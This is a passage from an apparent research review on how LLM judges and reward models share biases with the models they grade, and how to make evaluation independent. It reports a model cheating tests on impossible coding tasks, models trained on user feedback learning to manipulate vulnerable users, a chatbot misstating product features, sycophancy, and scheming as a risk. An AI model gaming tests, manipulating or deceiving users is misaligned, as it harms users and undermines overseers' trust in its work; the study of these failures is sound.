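The judge that doesn't favor warmth gives the most accurate scores but agrees least with the human raters. A developer who chose by agreement would pick the judge that favors warmth twice as much as the raters do. Even a judge that favors it four times as much as they do would agree with them more than the unbiased judge does. The example assumes that warmth is unrelated to quality, but if the criterion is how supported a user feels, some of that warmth is part of quality.

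The concern is realistic because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters tend to prefer agreeable answers. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) notes that good LLM judges often match the human consensus at least as well as individual raters match each other. A judge that has learned the raters' common taste and makes few random errors would match the consensus that well even if the taste were bad.

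A developer who knows how often human labels are wrong can correct the judge's measured error rates. But *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that this correction requires the judge's errors to be independent of the raters' errors, given the true label. The correction fails if the judge and the raters both reward warmth, because they then tend to make the same errors.

Comparing LLM judges with people reveals biases that people lack. *Judging the Judges* (2026) had people and five LLM judges compare 30 pairs of answers with and without formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of the judges chose the formatted answer 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with reply length at 0.87, compared with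 0.44 for human ratings. Comparing the judges only with each other would not have revealed either bias. But *Judging the Judges* defines a bias as a preference that human readers do not share, so a preference for warmth that judges and people share cannot count as one.

Asking the same judge again does not help either. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found two in commercial use that gave nearly the same verdicts when asked twice but strongly favoured an answer because of its position. Human raters can also be consistently wrong. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that a rater who always reads "helpful" as "emotionally supportive" will pass a consistency check. Such checks are still worth running, because they found that removing the least consistent raters changed the majority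 verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts.

### Moving a bias instead of removing it

When developers know that a reward model overvalues something, they usually correct its scores and test them again on a fixed set of answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove that such a test cannot show whether the correction will work in training.

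Suppose a reward model gives extra points for both length and confidence, and a developer subtracts the points for length. Scores on the test answers then no longer rise with length. If a producer's answers vary a lot in confidence, training will still favour the confident ones, whereas a producer whose answers all sound equally confident may improve in quality, because training has little difference in confidence to reinforce. The test gives the same result for both producers because it includes neither one's answers.

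Lamparth and colleagues construct four starting models with the same reward model, correction and test set. After training, one has improved without gaining another bias, one has improved but also gained a bias, one has gained a bias without improving, and one has become worse because the correction went too far. No fixed-set test can distinguish these outcomes, even if it includes the true quality of every test answer. This differs from the identification limit because the true quality is known here, but for the wrong set of responses.

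They also tried a length penalty in real training runs, using a small Llama model and a Skywork reward model. The table compares the average of four runs without a penalty to the average of four with the largest penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

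The penalty made answers shorter, as intended. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have thought the correction worked. But confidence became a worse guide to which answers were correct. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that training had moved from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. The comparison shows that the penalty caused these changes, but some of the lost accuracy might come from the shorter answers, which leave less room to work out a reply.

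Sycophancy did not change significantly in these runs, though it could in others. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controls for model and prompt, so a length penalty could favour sycophantic replies.

A published correction for length bias had a related problem. With all answers to one set of prompts pooled, it cut the average correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. But in comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which are the ones that matter in training, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers. In three of them, this bias was stronger than their original bias towards longer answers.

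Testing the trained model's answers can distinguish the four outcomes. The developer trains once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, then compares the two models' answers for true quality and for every other bias on a list. Lamparth and colleagues recommend listing at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a second starting model. They surveyed 30 published works on bias correction, and none reported all the evidence needed. Twelve reported an improvement in the trained model's answers but did not check what else had changed.

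This test detects only biases on the list, and it needs a measure of true quality that does not share the reward model's errors. A developer also cannot measure a judge's error rate once and apply it to later models. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on whose work it reads. Training can also change these rates, as it did in the GSM8K experiments.

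### How many true answers a judge can save

Even if a developer must collect true answers, a judge might reduce the number needed. The standard method, prediction-powered inference, uses a few true labels to correct a judge's many labels. Suppose a judge accepts 80 percent of a producer's 10,000 answers. An expert checks a random 100 of them and finds 70 correct, while the judge had accepted 82 of the same 100. The judge overstated quality by 12 points in this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 68 percent. The correction works whatever the judge's biases, provided that the expert's labels are right.

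Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many expert labels this can save. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, no unbiased method that samples answers at random can make each true label worth more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without a judge. They then prove that $\rho^2$ is at most one half whenever the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the producer's answers are. In that case, even unlimited judge verdicts can at best halve the number of true labels.

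Suppose the producer is right 90 percent of the time. The judge rejects every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones, so it is also right 90 percent of the time, but only half of its rejections are correct. Here $\rho^2$ is about 0.44, so each true label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. A developer who would have needed 1,000 labels still needs about 556.

High agreement with the truth does not guarantee even that. A judge that accepts everything is also right 90 percent of the time about this producer, but its verdicts carry no information, save no labels, and overrate the producer by 10 points. In general, a judge with 90 percent agreement can be wrong about a model's average score by up to 10 points in either direction, so it can reliably rank two models only if they differ by more than 20 points.

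In experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, adding a judge's scores less than doubled the usefulness of each true label in almost every case, and often fell far short of doubling it. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the exception was when strong judges graded a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped somewhat, but still less than doubled each label's usefulness when the judge graded a model stronger than itself.

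The limit is looser when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the producer, each true label could be worth up to 20. Checking a proposed factorisation is easier than finding one, but judging whether advice to a grieving person is good may be as hard as writing it. Dorner and colleagues note that the same limit applies to crowdworkers if their majority vote is less accurate than the model they evaluate.

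The result is about measuring a model's average quality, and precise measurement takes many labels. It is consistent with the finding that true answers on 1 percent of prompts kept one training run almost stable, because those answers only had to stop certain mistakes from increasing the reward overall.

### Replacing true answers with assumptions

The identification limit applies when nothing is assumed about how errors behave, so a developer who makes assumptions about them can sometimes get past it. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses differences in how strongly a bias affects each judge. If a preference for long answers is strong in some judges and weak in others, it produces a different pattern of correlations between their scores than quality does, since quality should affect all the judges. *CARE* separates the scores into a few common factors, treats the strongest as quality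 and weights the judges accordingly.

The method needs no labels. In tests on 12 public datasets with panels of 11 to 20 small models, it had the lowest error on all six scoring tasks and the highest accuracy on five of the six others. Its largest improvement was on UltraFeedback, where it reduced error by 26.8 percent compared with majority voting and about 9 percent compared with a plain average. But the ratings in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4, and several of the other datasets use human preferences. If the judges share the tastes of whoever supplied the ratings, scores that reflect those tastes will count as accurate. On GSM8K, where correctness is known, Afrin and Shihab found that *CARE* picked a correct answer 9.2 percent of the time, compared with 10.0 percent for a plain average, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

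This approach depends on the assumption that quality is the strongest influence the judges' scores share. That is plausible when the answers range from good to bad, but less so late in training, when a producer's answers to a prompt may be about equally good but differ in warmth. The strongest shared influence could then be warmth. When the assumption is in doubt, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers to identify the quality factor, though this reintroduces the raters' own taste.

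*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates error rates from one model's repeated judgements, assuming that the judgements are better than chance. That assumption is usually safe, but on a set of popular misconceptions that the model judges to be true, the method could count the model's errors as correct.

Even weaker assumptions are enough to show that some judges are inaccurate. Suppose two judges mark 100 answers as right or wrong and disagree on 30. Exactly one of them is wrong each time they disagree, so they made at least 30 errors between them, and at least one judge made 15 or more. They cannot both be 90 percent accurate, whatever the true answers are.

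*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this to tests with more than two possible grades. The method goes through every possible number of correct answers of each type and checks whether all the judges could meet a required accuracy. It raises an alarm if there is no case in which they all could. In principle, it gives no false alarms as long as each question has one correct grade.

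The paper's own example is less convincing, because its alarm should not have gone off. Two graders, GPT-4 and a group of researchers, compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and chose the first, the second or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that they cannot both be at least 50 percent accurate on each of these three outcomes. But their choices are compatible with an answer key of 7 wins for the first answer, 13 for the second and 5 ties. Under that key, GPT-4 could be right on 4, 10 and 5 of these respectively, and the researchers on 4, 13 and 3, which is more than half in every case.

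Even a logically sound alarm doesn't identify which judge is at fault, and it doesn't go off when the judges agree on a wrong answer. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests adding a proposed answer key to the panel as if it were another judge. If this sets off the alarm, either a judge has failed or the answer key is wrong.

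## What would independence require in practice?

An evaluator becomes more independent when its evidence comes from a source that the producer's mistakes don't affect. Developers can change the evidence, the human raters, the model that judges or the organisation that runs the check. Each change removes some shared errors and leaves others. Checking against exact answers has the best experimental support, but only some of the questions people ask have exact answers.

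### Exact checks

When a program compares a final answer with a stored one, or runs code against tests, the result doesn't depend on a confident tone, a friendly opening, or beliefs learned from the web. Exact checks can therefore remove both the stylistic preferences and the false beliefs that a model shares with its evaluator. In one training run, using true answers for only 1 percent of prompts kept training almost stable.

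A check is independent only for the properties covered by its specification, the exact statement of what counts as correct. Suppose a developer tests a sorting function by checking that its output is in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list passes every test. The developer could also require the output to contain every value in the input, but a function that drops repeated values might still pass. If one language model wrote both the function and the tests, both may fail to account for repeated values, and the tests would not catch this shared error.

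Proof checkers have the same limit. Lean, a widely used one, verifies that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules, but not that the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. An author who overlooks this can prove a theorem that is not about ordinary subtraction.

A producer may also learn to pass the check without doing the task. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, cite a test in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, and it tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default. Keeping the tests where the producer can't edit them blocks the crudest cheating, but doesn't fill gaps in the specification.

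Most answers have no exact check, so developers can instead give an LLM judge tools. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) let judges search the web and run code. For one test, the researchers took pairs of long factual answers and inserted errors into one answer in each pair. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o picked the better answer 63 percent of the time without tools and 81 percent with them. With a more detailed prompt that asked the judge to write its own answer first, the figures were 78 and 80 percent. The detailed prompt alone therefore gave most of the improvement that tools gave with the simple prompt. Across all their tests, the tools helped in many cases but not all.

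Search can correct a judge's faulty memory, but a language model still interprets the search results, which may seem to confirm a myth that is common on the web. The code tool has a similar weakness because it can write its own tests and passes only its conclusion to the judge.

### Ratings after the consequences

A user who rates advice immediately is partly predicting how it will turn out, and the advice itself shapes that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove this influence by showing evaluators the consequences before asking for a rating, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

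Liang and colleagues set their main test in a simulated online shop. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot about three options. The chatbot can see the full product table, but the customer can't. The researchers trained one version of a small Llama model on ratings given right after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the customer had learned whether the purchase met the requirement. In training, a larger Llama model played the customer, simulated the outcome and gave the ratings.

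Two hundred people then shopped with one version or the other. True utility is −1 for a product that lacks the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
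| Satisfaction once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received indistinguishable immediate ratings, although one left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. In one example, that chatbot claimed two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

Liang and colleagues point out that simulated outcomes can be wrong without giving the chatbot a reason to deceive, because nothing the chatbot writes changes the simulation. This argument covers errors that the chatbot causes by persuasion, but not errors already in the simulating model. In the shop, a product table settles whether a television has 8K resolution. But if the question is whether vitamin C halves the length of a cold, and the simulating model wrongly predicts that it does, the simulated user will recover early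 and reward the false advice.

Real outcomes avoid this problem but can still mislead. The woman who took antibiotics for flu would probably feel better a week later with or without the pills, and might then rate the sycophantic reply even higher. Hindsight works best when the outcome comes quickly and clearly depends on the advice. Hindsight training also reduced sycophancy only slightly. On a separate test where lower is better, the original model scored 68.5 percent, the version trained on immediate ratings 70.0 percent, and the hindsight version 66.7 percent.

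### Raters other than the person addressed

People may rate a reply lower because it disagrees with them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. Simulated users repeatedly challenged its answers to questions about common misconceptions. The version told to put accuracy first scored 81.9 percent, the version with no special instructions 59.6 percent, and the version told to agree even at the expense of accuracy 8.7 percent. But when 398 people used the four versions to discuss policy or improve an email, they rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any other.

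The participants were talking about opinions and drafts, so they weren't rejecting correct answers about misconceptions. The instructions also changed both the model's manner and its accuracy. The study is good evidence that users' approval is a poor guide to how a model holds up under pressure, but it doesn't show that users dislike accuracy itself.

Training directly on users' feedback adds a danger that average ratings hide. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, as few as 2 percent of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to recognise those users and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

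An outside rater has no wish to be proved right in someone else's quarrel, but may still fail to notice that a reply took sides. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice. It replied to each post once in its default manner, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The friend replies endorsed the poster's view of events more often than the therapist replies did. Ninety-four adults who had not written the posts rated a sample of the replies, and found the friend and therapist versions about equally helpful (averages of 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4). They did not clearly reward or penalise endorsement.

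The raters also looked for endorsement directly. Two clinically trained raters both found it in 30 instances, and a majority of the lay raters caught only 18 of these (60 percent). Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 75 percent. The two trained raters agreed only moderately on endorsement, so these 30 were probably the clearer cases. Endorsement can also be right, for example when someone really has treated the poster badly.

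The role given to raters also matters, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspect from the contrast between Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, imagining themselves in a dispute was enough to make people favour flattery, so a developer should ask raters to judge a stranger's conversation rather than put themselves in the user's place.

Presenting a conversation to an LLM judge as someone else's may help in a similar way. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how seven models reacted to the same stories and opinions when the text was the user's own or an unnamed third party's. The models softened or withheld negative judgements when addressing the author. A developer can easily present conversations to a judge this way, though the study measured models' replies and not their grades.

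Outside raters are a poor substitute for the user in judging how a reply felt. *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026) cites one study in which clinicians reading patients' questions found a chatbot's answers more empathetic than doctors' answers, and another in which participants in conversations found chatbots less empathetic than human partners. It makes sense to ask the user whether a reply was comforting and have someone else check whether it was correct.

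### Separate scales for manner and correctness

When an answer gets a single overall score, a pleasant manner can make up for a mistake. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared people's overall scores for answers with the specific errors annotators found in them. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such scores learns to give factual errors little weight.

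Better instructions may help. The raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) were instructed to judge the substance of answers, and they wrote down their reasons. A language model classified 90.1 percent of these reasons as mentioning qualities close to helpfulness or correctness, 5.9 percent as mentioning style, and 1.4 percent as mentioning features associated with sycophancy. But raters who mistake flattery for objectivity, as Cheng and colleagues' participants did, would presumably give objectivity as their reason.

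Giving one rater several scales is not enough either. In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024), crowdworkers' scores clustered more tightly in the middle when they rated several criteria together than when they rated one at a time. This probably reflects a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every specific rating.

Scales with different names can also measure the same thing. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared how experts, crowdworkers and language models answered 21 questions about 200 supportive conversations. One set of nine scales covered, among other things, whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed and accepted. The experts' other ratings predicted more than 90 percent of the variation in eight of these scales,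 so answering all nine added little information.

Experts agreed most on behaviour that anyone can point to in the text. On a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, they typically agreed at 0.77 on whether a reply gave practical advice but at only 0.43 on whether it showed understanding. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, with a median of 0.60 across the 21 questions compared with 0.58 among the experts. Crowdworkers agreed with them less. None of the questions covered whether the advice was true, so a judge could match the experts on all of them and still approve of a reply that was warm but false.

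The three scales in Chi and colleagues' study separate warmth from agreement. They measure comfort, reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsement, and endorsement was almost uncorrelated with comfort (0.04). Telling the model to act as a therapist raised comfort by 0.48 standard deviations and lowered endorsement by 0.10, while telling it to act as a friend raised comfort by 0.35 and endorsement by 0.21. A developer who measured only comfort would have seen two similar improvements. With separate scales, a developer can reward comfort without rewarding agreement, as long as whoever scores endorsement can recognise it.

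### Help with fact-checking

Outside raters with well-designed scales can still lack knowledge. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested ways for people and an AI system to check facts together. They used 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini, with reference labels from especially careful human raters. The AI searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict 50 times per sentence. Its majority verdict was right 87.7 percent of the time, versus 80.6 percent for the majority verdict of several human raters.

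The AI's confidence was the share of its valid verdicts that agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62 percent or less, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and the people were right 71.3 percent of the time. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same sentences, which inflates the result, but the combined verdicts beat the AI alone across a range of cut-offs.

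Human raters who saw the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation relied on it too much, including when it was wrong. Showing them only its search results and quoted evidence raised the combined accuracy to 91.3 percent. This kind of help gives raters knowledge they lack without passing on the AI's conclusion, which could lead them to share its errors. The benefit disappeared as raters gained practice, so a developer would need to keep testing whether the help still improves accuracy.

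The arrangement doesn't address falsehoods that the AI consistently judges to be true. If it gives the same wrong verdict 50 times out of 50, no person sees the sentence. Also sending people a random sample of the confident verdicts would at least show how often this happens.

### A different lineage

An evaluator built on a different base model avoids biases that come from the producer's starting point. It also protects better against traits hidden in numbers than against habits carried by ordinary text. Carebot, the chatbot in *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers*, shows how easily an evaluation can become circular. The language model GLM 5.2 wrote Carebot's training data, the reference replies came from that same data, and GLM 5.2 was also the main judge. Carebot scored better on these measures, but users rated it no higher overall and more often found its replies too practical. Part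 of this difference may be because the judge scored single replies while users judged whole conversations.

Disclosing an evaluator's lineage would let a developer find such a loop before trusting the scores, though disclosure alone removes no errors. A useful disclosure would name the evaluator's base model, the models that wrote or selected its training text, the source of its preference data and the author of its rubric. It would also have to trace these sources back more than one step, because preference leakage can pass through an intermediate model. Nearly all models would still have trained on the same web pages, and a list of parent models would not show which myths came from those pages. Nobody has yet measured whether disclosure leads developers to choose better evaluators.

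### Evaluators kept out of training

A developer can also hold one evaluator back and use it only to test the finished model. Because the producer never trains against this evaluator, it can't learn the errors that only this evaluator makes. The test can still miss errors that the held-out and training evaluators share. In the earlier example of picking the best of 16 answers, a second judge that shared the first judge's error still overstated the gain by half.

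How well a held-out evaluator works depends on what it shares with the training evaluator. PaLM 2 detected declines in quality that a related reward model missed, but OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update had the same bias as the update's training signal.

Repeated use also weakens a held-out evaluator. If a developer trains 16 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest held-out score, the choice favours whatever that evaluator overrates, just as choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers does. Ideally, a developer would rarely use a held-out evaluator and would not choose between models by its score.

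### Making a cue useless for earning reward

Another option is to change how the evaluator itself is trained. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose *Epistemic Independence Training* in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*. The method teaches a language model to ignore misleading cues in its prompt. They added a claim such as "90% of people choose B" to multiple-choice questions. The claim pointed to the right answer in half the questions and to a wrong one in the other half, so the model could not rely on it.

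The model earned a point for each correct answer, plus a bonus if that answer went against the claim. It lost the same amount as the bonus if it followed the claim to a wrong answer. If the claim was correct, the model earned nothing extra for agreeing and lost points for contradicting it. A model that has to guess between two options does better by always opposing the claim if the penalty for contradicting a correct claim is less than twice the penalty for following a wrong one, and better by always following the claim if it is more than twice.

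Training made a Qwen model with 4 billion weights more accurate on questions in new subjects without making it contrary. Its accuracy rose from 70.1 to 83.3 percent when the majority claim it saw was false, and from 83.8 to 91.9 percent when the claim was true. Balancing true and false claims in training was important, because when Wang and colleagues trained only on false ones, the model learned to reject claims in general and more often changed its answer when the claim was true.

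The skill carried over to some other cues. With distracting information, accuracy rose from 45.9 to 85.0 percent, but with false appeals to authority it rose only from 73.1 to 75.6 percent. In cases where the correct answer came second, accuracy fell from 47.7 to 40.9 percent. A small Llama model also improved with false majority claims, but only from 25.4 to 38.7 percent, which is still worse than guessing between two options.

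A developer could treat warmth the same way, by training a judge on pairs where the warmer answer is correct exactly half the time. Treating warmth as a sign of truth would then not help the judge pick the correct answer. This is untested, since Wang and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions with artificial cues and left judging for future work. The method also needs questions with known answers, and it can't correct a false belief if the answer key contains the same error.

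### Outside organisations

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking systems and software, divides independence into technical, managerial and financial parts, as the National Academies did for the Space Shuttle. Managerial and financial independence mainly prevent a developer from leaving out an awkward test or hiding its result. An outside body that chose its own tests might have included the sycophancy test that was missing before the GPT-4o update.

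In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results in August. Neither company chose the tests for its own models, which increased managerial independence. But the two companies train their models in similar ways, so the exchange was less suited to finding errors they shared.

Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside organizations test some models before release. An outside auditor's contract and budget can protect its freedom to report, but its errors depend on its methods. If it grades answers with the developer's LLM judge, it will mostly reproduce the developer's scores.

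Recruiting new raters may not help much if they come from the same population as the existing ones. Suppose a company's lay raters miss 40 percent of the replies that endorse a user's mistaken view, as Chi and colleagues' raters did. If an auditor's raters miss 40 percent independently, only 16 percent get past both groups. If both groups miss the same replies, 40 percent still get through and the audit has added nothing. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that shared working conditions can also bias raters' judgements in the same direction, and that quality checks based on agreement between raters don't remove this bias. An auditor would therefore need to show what errors its raters and judges make, as well as who pays them.

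### When safety evidence only looks independent

Counting correlated checks as independent can make a system look far safer than it is. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, where harm occurs only if all ten fail. The probability of harm is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion, if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

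Very little correlation between failures is enough to undo most of the protection. If there is a 1 percent chance of a condition that makes all ten techniques fail, and they otherwise fail independently, the probability of harm is about 1 percent. That is a hundred million times what it would be if the techniques were fully independent.

Dung and Mai listed seven conditions under which safety techniques might fail and judged which of seven techniques each condition would affect. They concluded that training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of these weaknesses. One is that judging an answer may not be much easier than producing it. They call the analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than measured failures. Two techniques can also share a weakness without failing on the same occasion.

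Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, apply the same concern to AI systems that do safety research. They imagine ten papers, each with some evidence that a new model isn't *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing its own objective. Suppose scheming and not scheming seem equally likely beforehand, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the combined odds are 1,024 to 1 against scheming, so the probability of scheming is about 0.1 percent. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption and together carry only as much information as one, the odds are 2 to 1 and the probability is 33 percent. Treating these papers as independent would therefore greatly underestimate the probability of scheming, even if each paper were correct about its own results.

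On this argument, correlations in the evidence have three sources. The AI researchers may share weights, training data or a reward model, the human reviewers may share biases, and the studies may share methods and concepts. Training the AI researchers on human approval makes this worse, because the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. The argument is a forecast about future research programmes, and no one has measured how strongly such evidence is correlated.

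### Accuracy against independence

A more independent evaluator may also be a worse one, as Meta worried when it built the Llama 2 reward models. Dung and Mai argue, however, that a technique that fails more often can deserve priority if it fails on different occasions from the rest. Either view can be right, depending on the size of the errors.

Suppose a developer already uses evaluator A, whose errors have a variance of 1, and can add one more evaluator. Evaluator B is more accurate, with an error variance of 0.8, but 0.7 of this comes from an error it shares with A. Evaluator C is less accurate than either, with an error variance of 1.5, but its errors are unrelated to A's. The table gives the error variance of the combined score. The best weights are those that minimize this variance.

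| Evaluators | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| A and C, if C's variance is 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| A and C, if C's variance is 4 | 1.25 | 0.80 |

When C's variance is 1.5, C improves the score more than B does, although C has almost twice B's error. When C's variance is 4, averaging A and C with equal weights is worse than using A alone, and even the best weights give a slightly worse result than combining A with B. C is the better choice as long as its variance is below 2.2 with equal weights, or about 3.4 with the best ones. The developer needs some answers whose true quality is known to find the best weights or to know which row of the table applies.

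Jain and colleagues' human fact-checkers were 7 points less accurate than the AI overall, yet they raised the combined accuracy because they did better on the sentences where the AI was unsure. If they had been wrong on the same sentences as the AI, handing them those sentences would not have helped.

### Measuring shared error before relying on an evaluator

The following procedure needs a few hundred answers whose true quality someone can establish.

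1. Define the criterion and keep it separate from manner. Collect answers from the current producer, and make sure to include some that the evaluator scored very highly, since training will make answers like those more common.

2. Establish the true quality of each answer without using the evaluator or its relatives. Use exact checks where they exist, and otherwise specialists who work from evidence. If the reference is itself unreliable, use two references whose errors are unrelated.

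3. Count how many of the producer's wrong answers the evaluator accepts, and compare this with wrong answers of similar difficulty from an unrelated model. Suppose it accepts 40 of the producer's 100 wrong answers and 20 of the other model's 100. The gap of 20 points, with a 95 percent interval of about 8 to 32, suggests errors that the evaluator shares with this producer in particular. The 40 percent matters even without a gap, because training can reinforce any wrong answer that the evaluator accepts.

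4. For a panel, count how often all the members are wrong together, and how often most of them are. Checking pairs isn't enough, because, as Bowkis and colleagues note, a group can be dependent even when no two of its members are.

5. Test suspected biases directly. Give the evaluator pairs of answers with the same facts and different warmth, then pairs with the same warmth and different facts. If it is meant to score correctness, the first kind of change shouldn't affect its scores and the second should.

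6. Try any additional evaluator on the same answers. Choose the one that most reduces the error of the combined score, even if another is more accurate alone, and confirm the choice on answers that played no part in it.

7. Repeat the measurements on new answers during training, and include other biases, because correcting one can strengthen another. If the evaluator starts accepting a larger share of wrong answers, pause training, however well the scores are rising.
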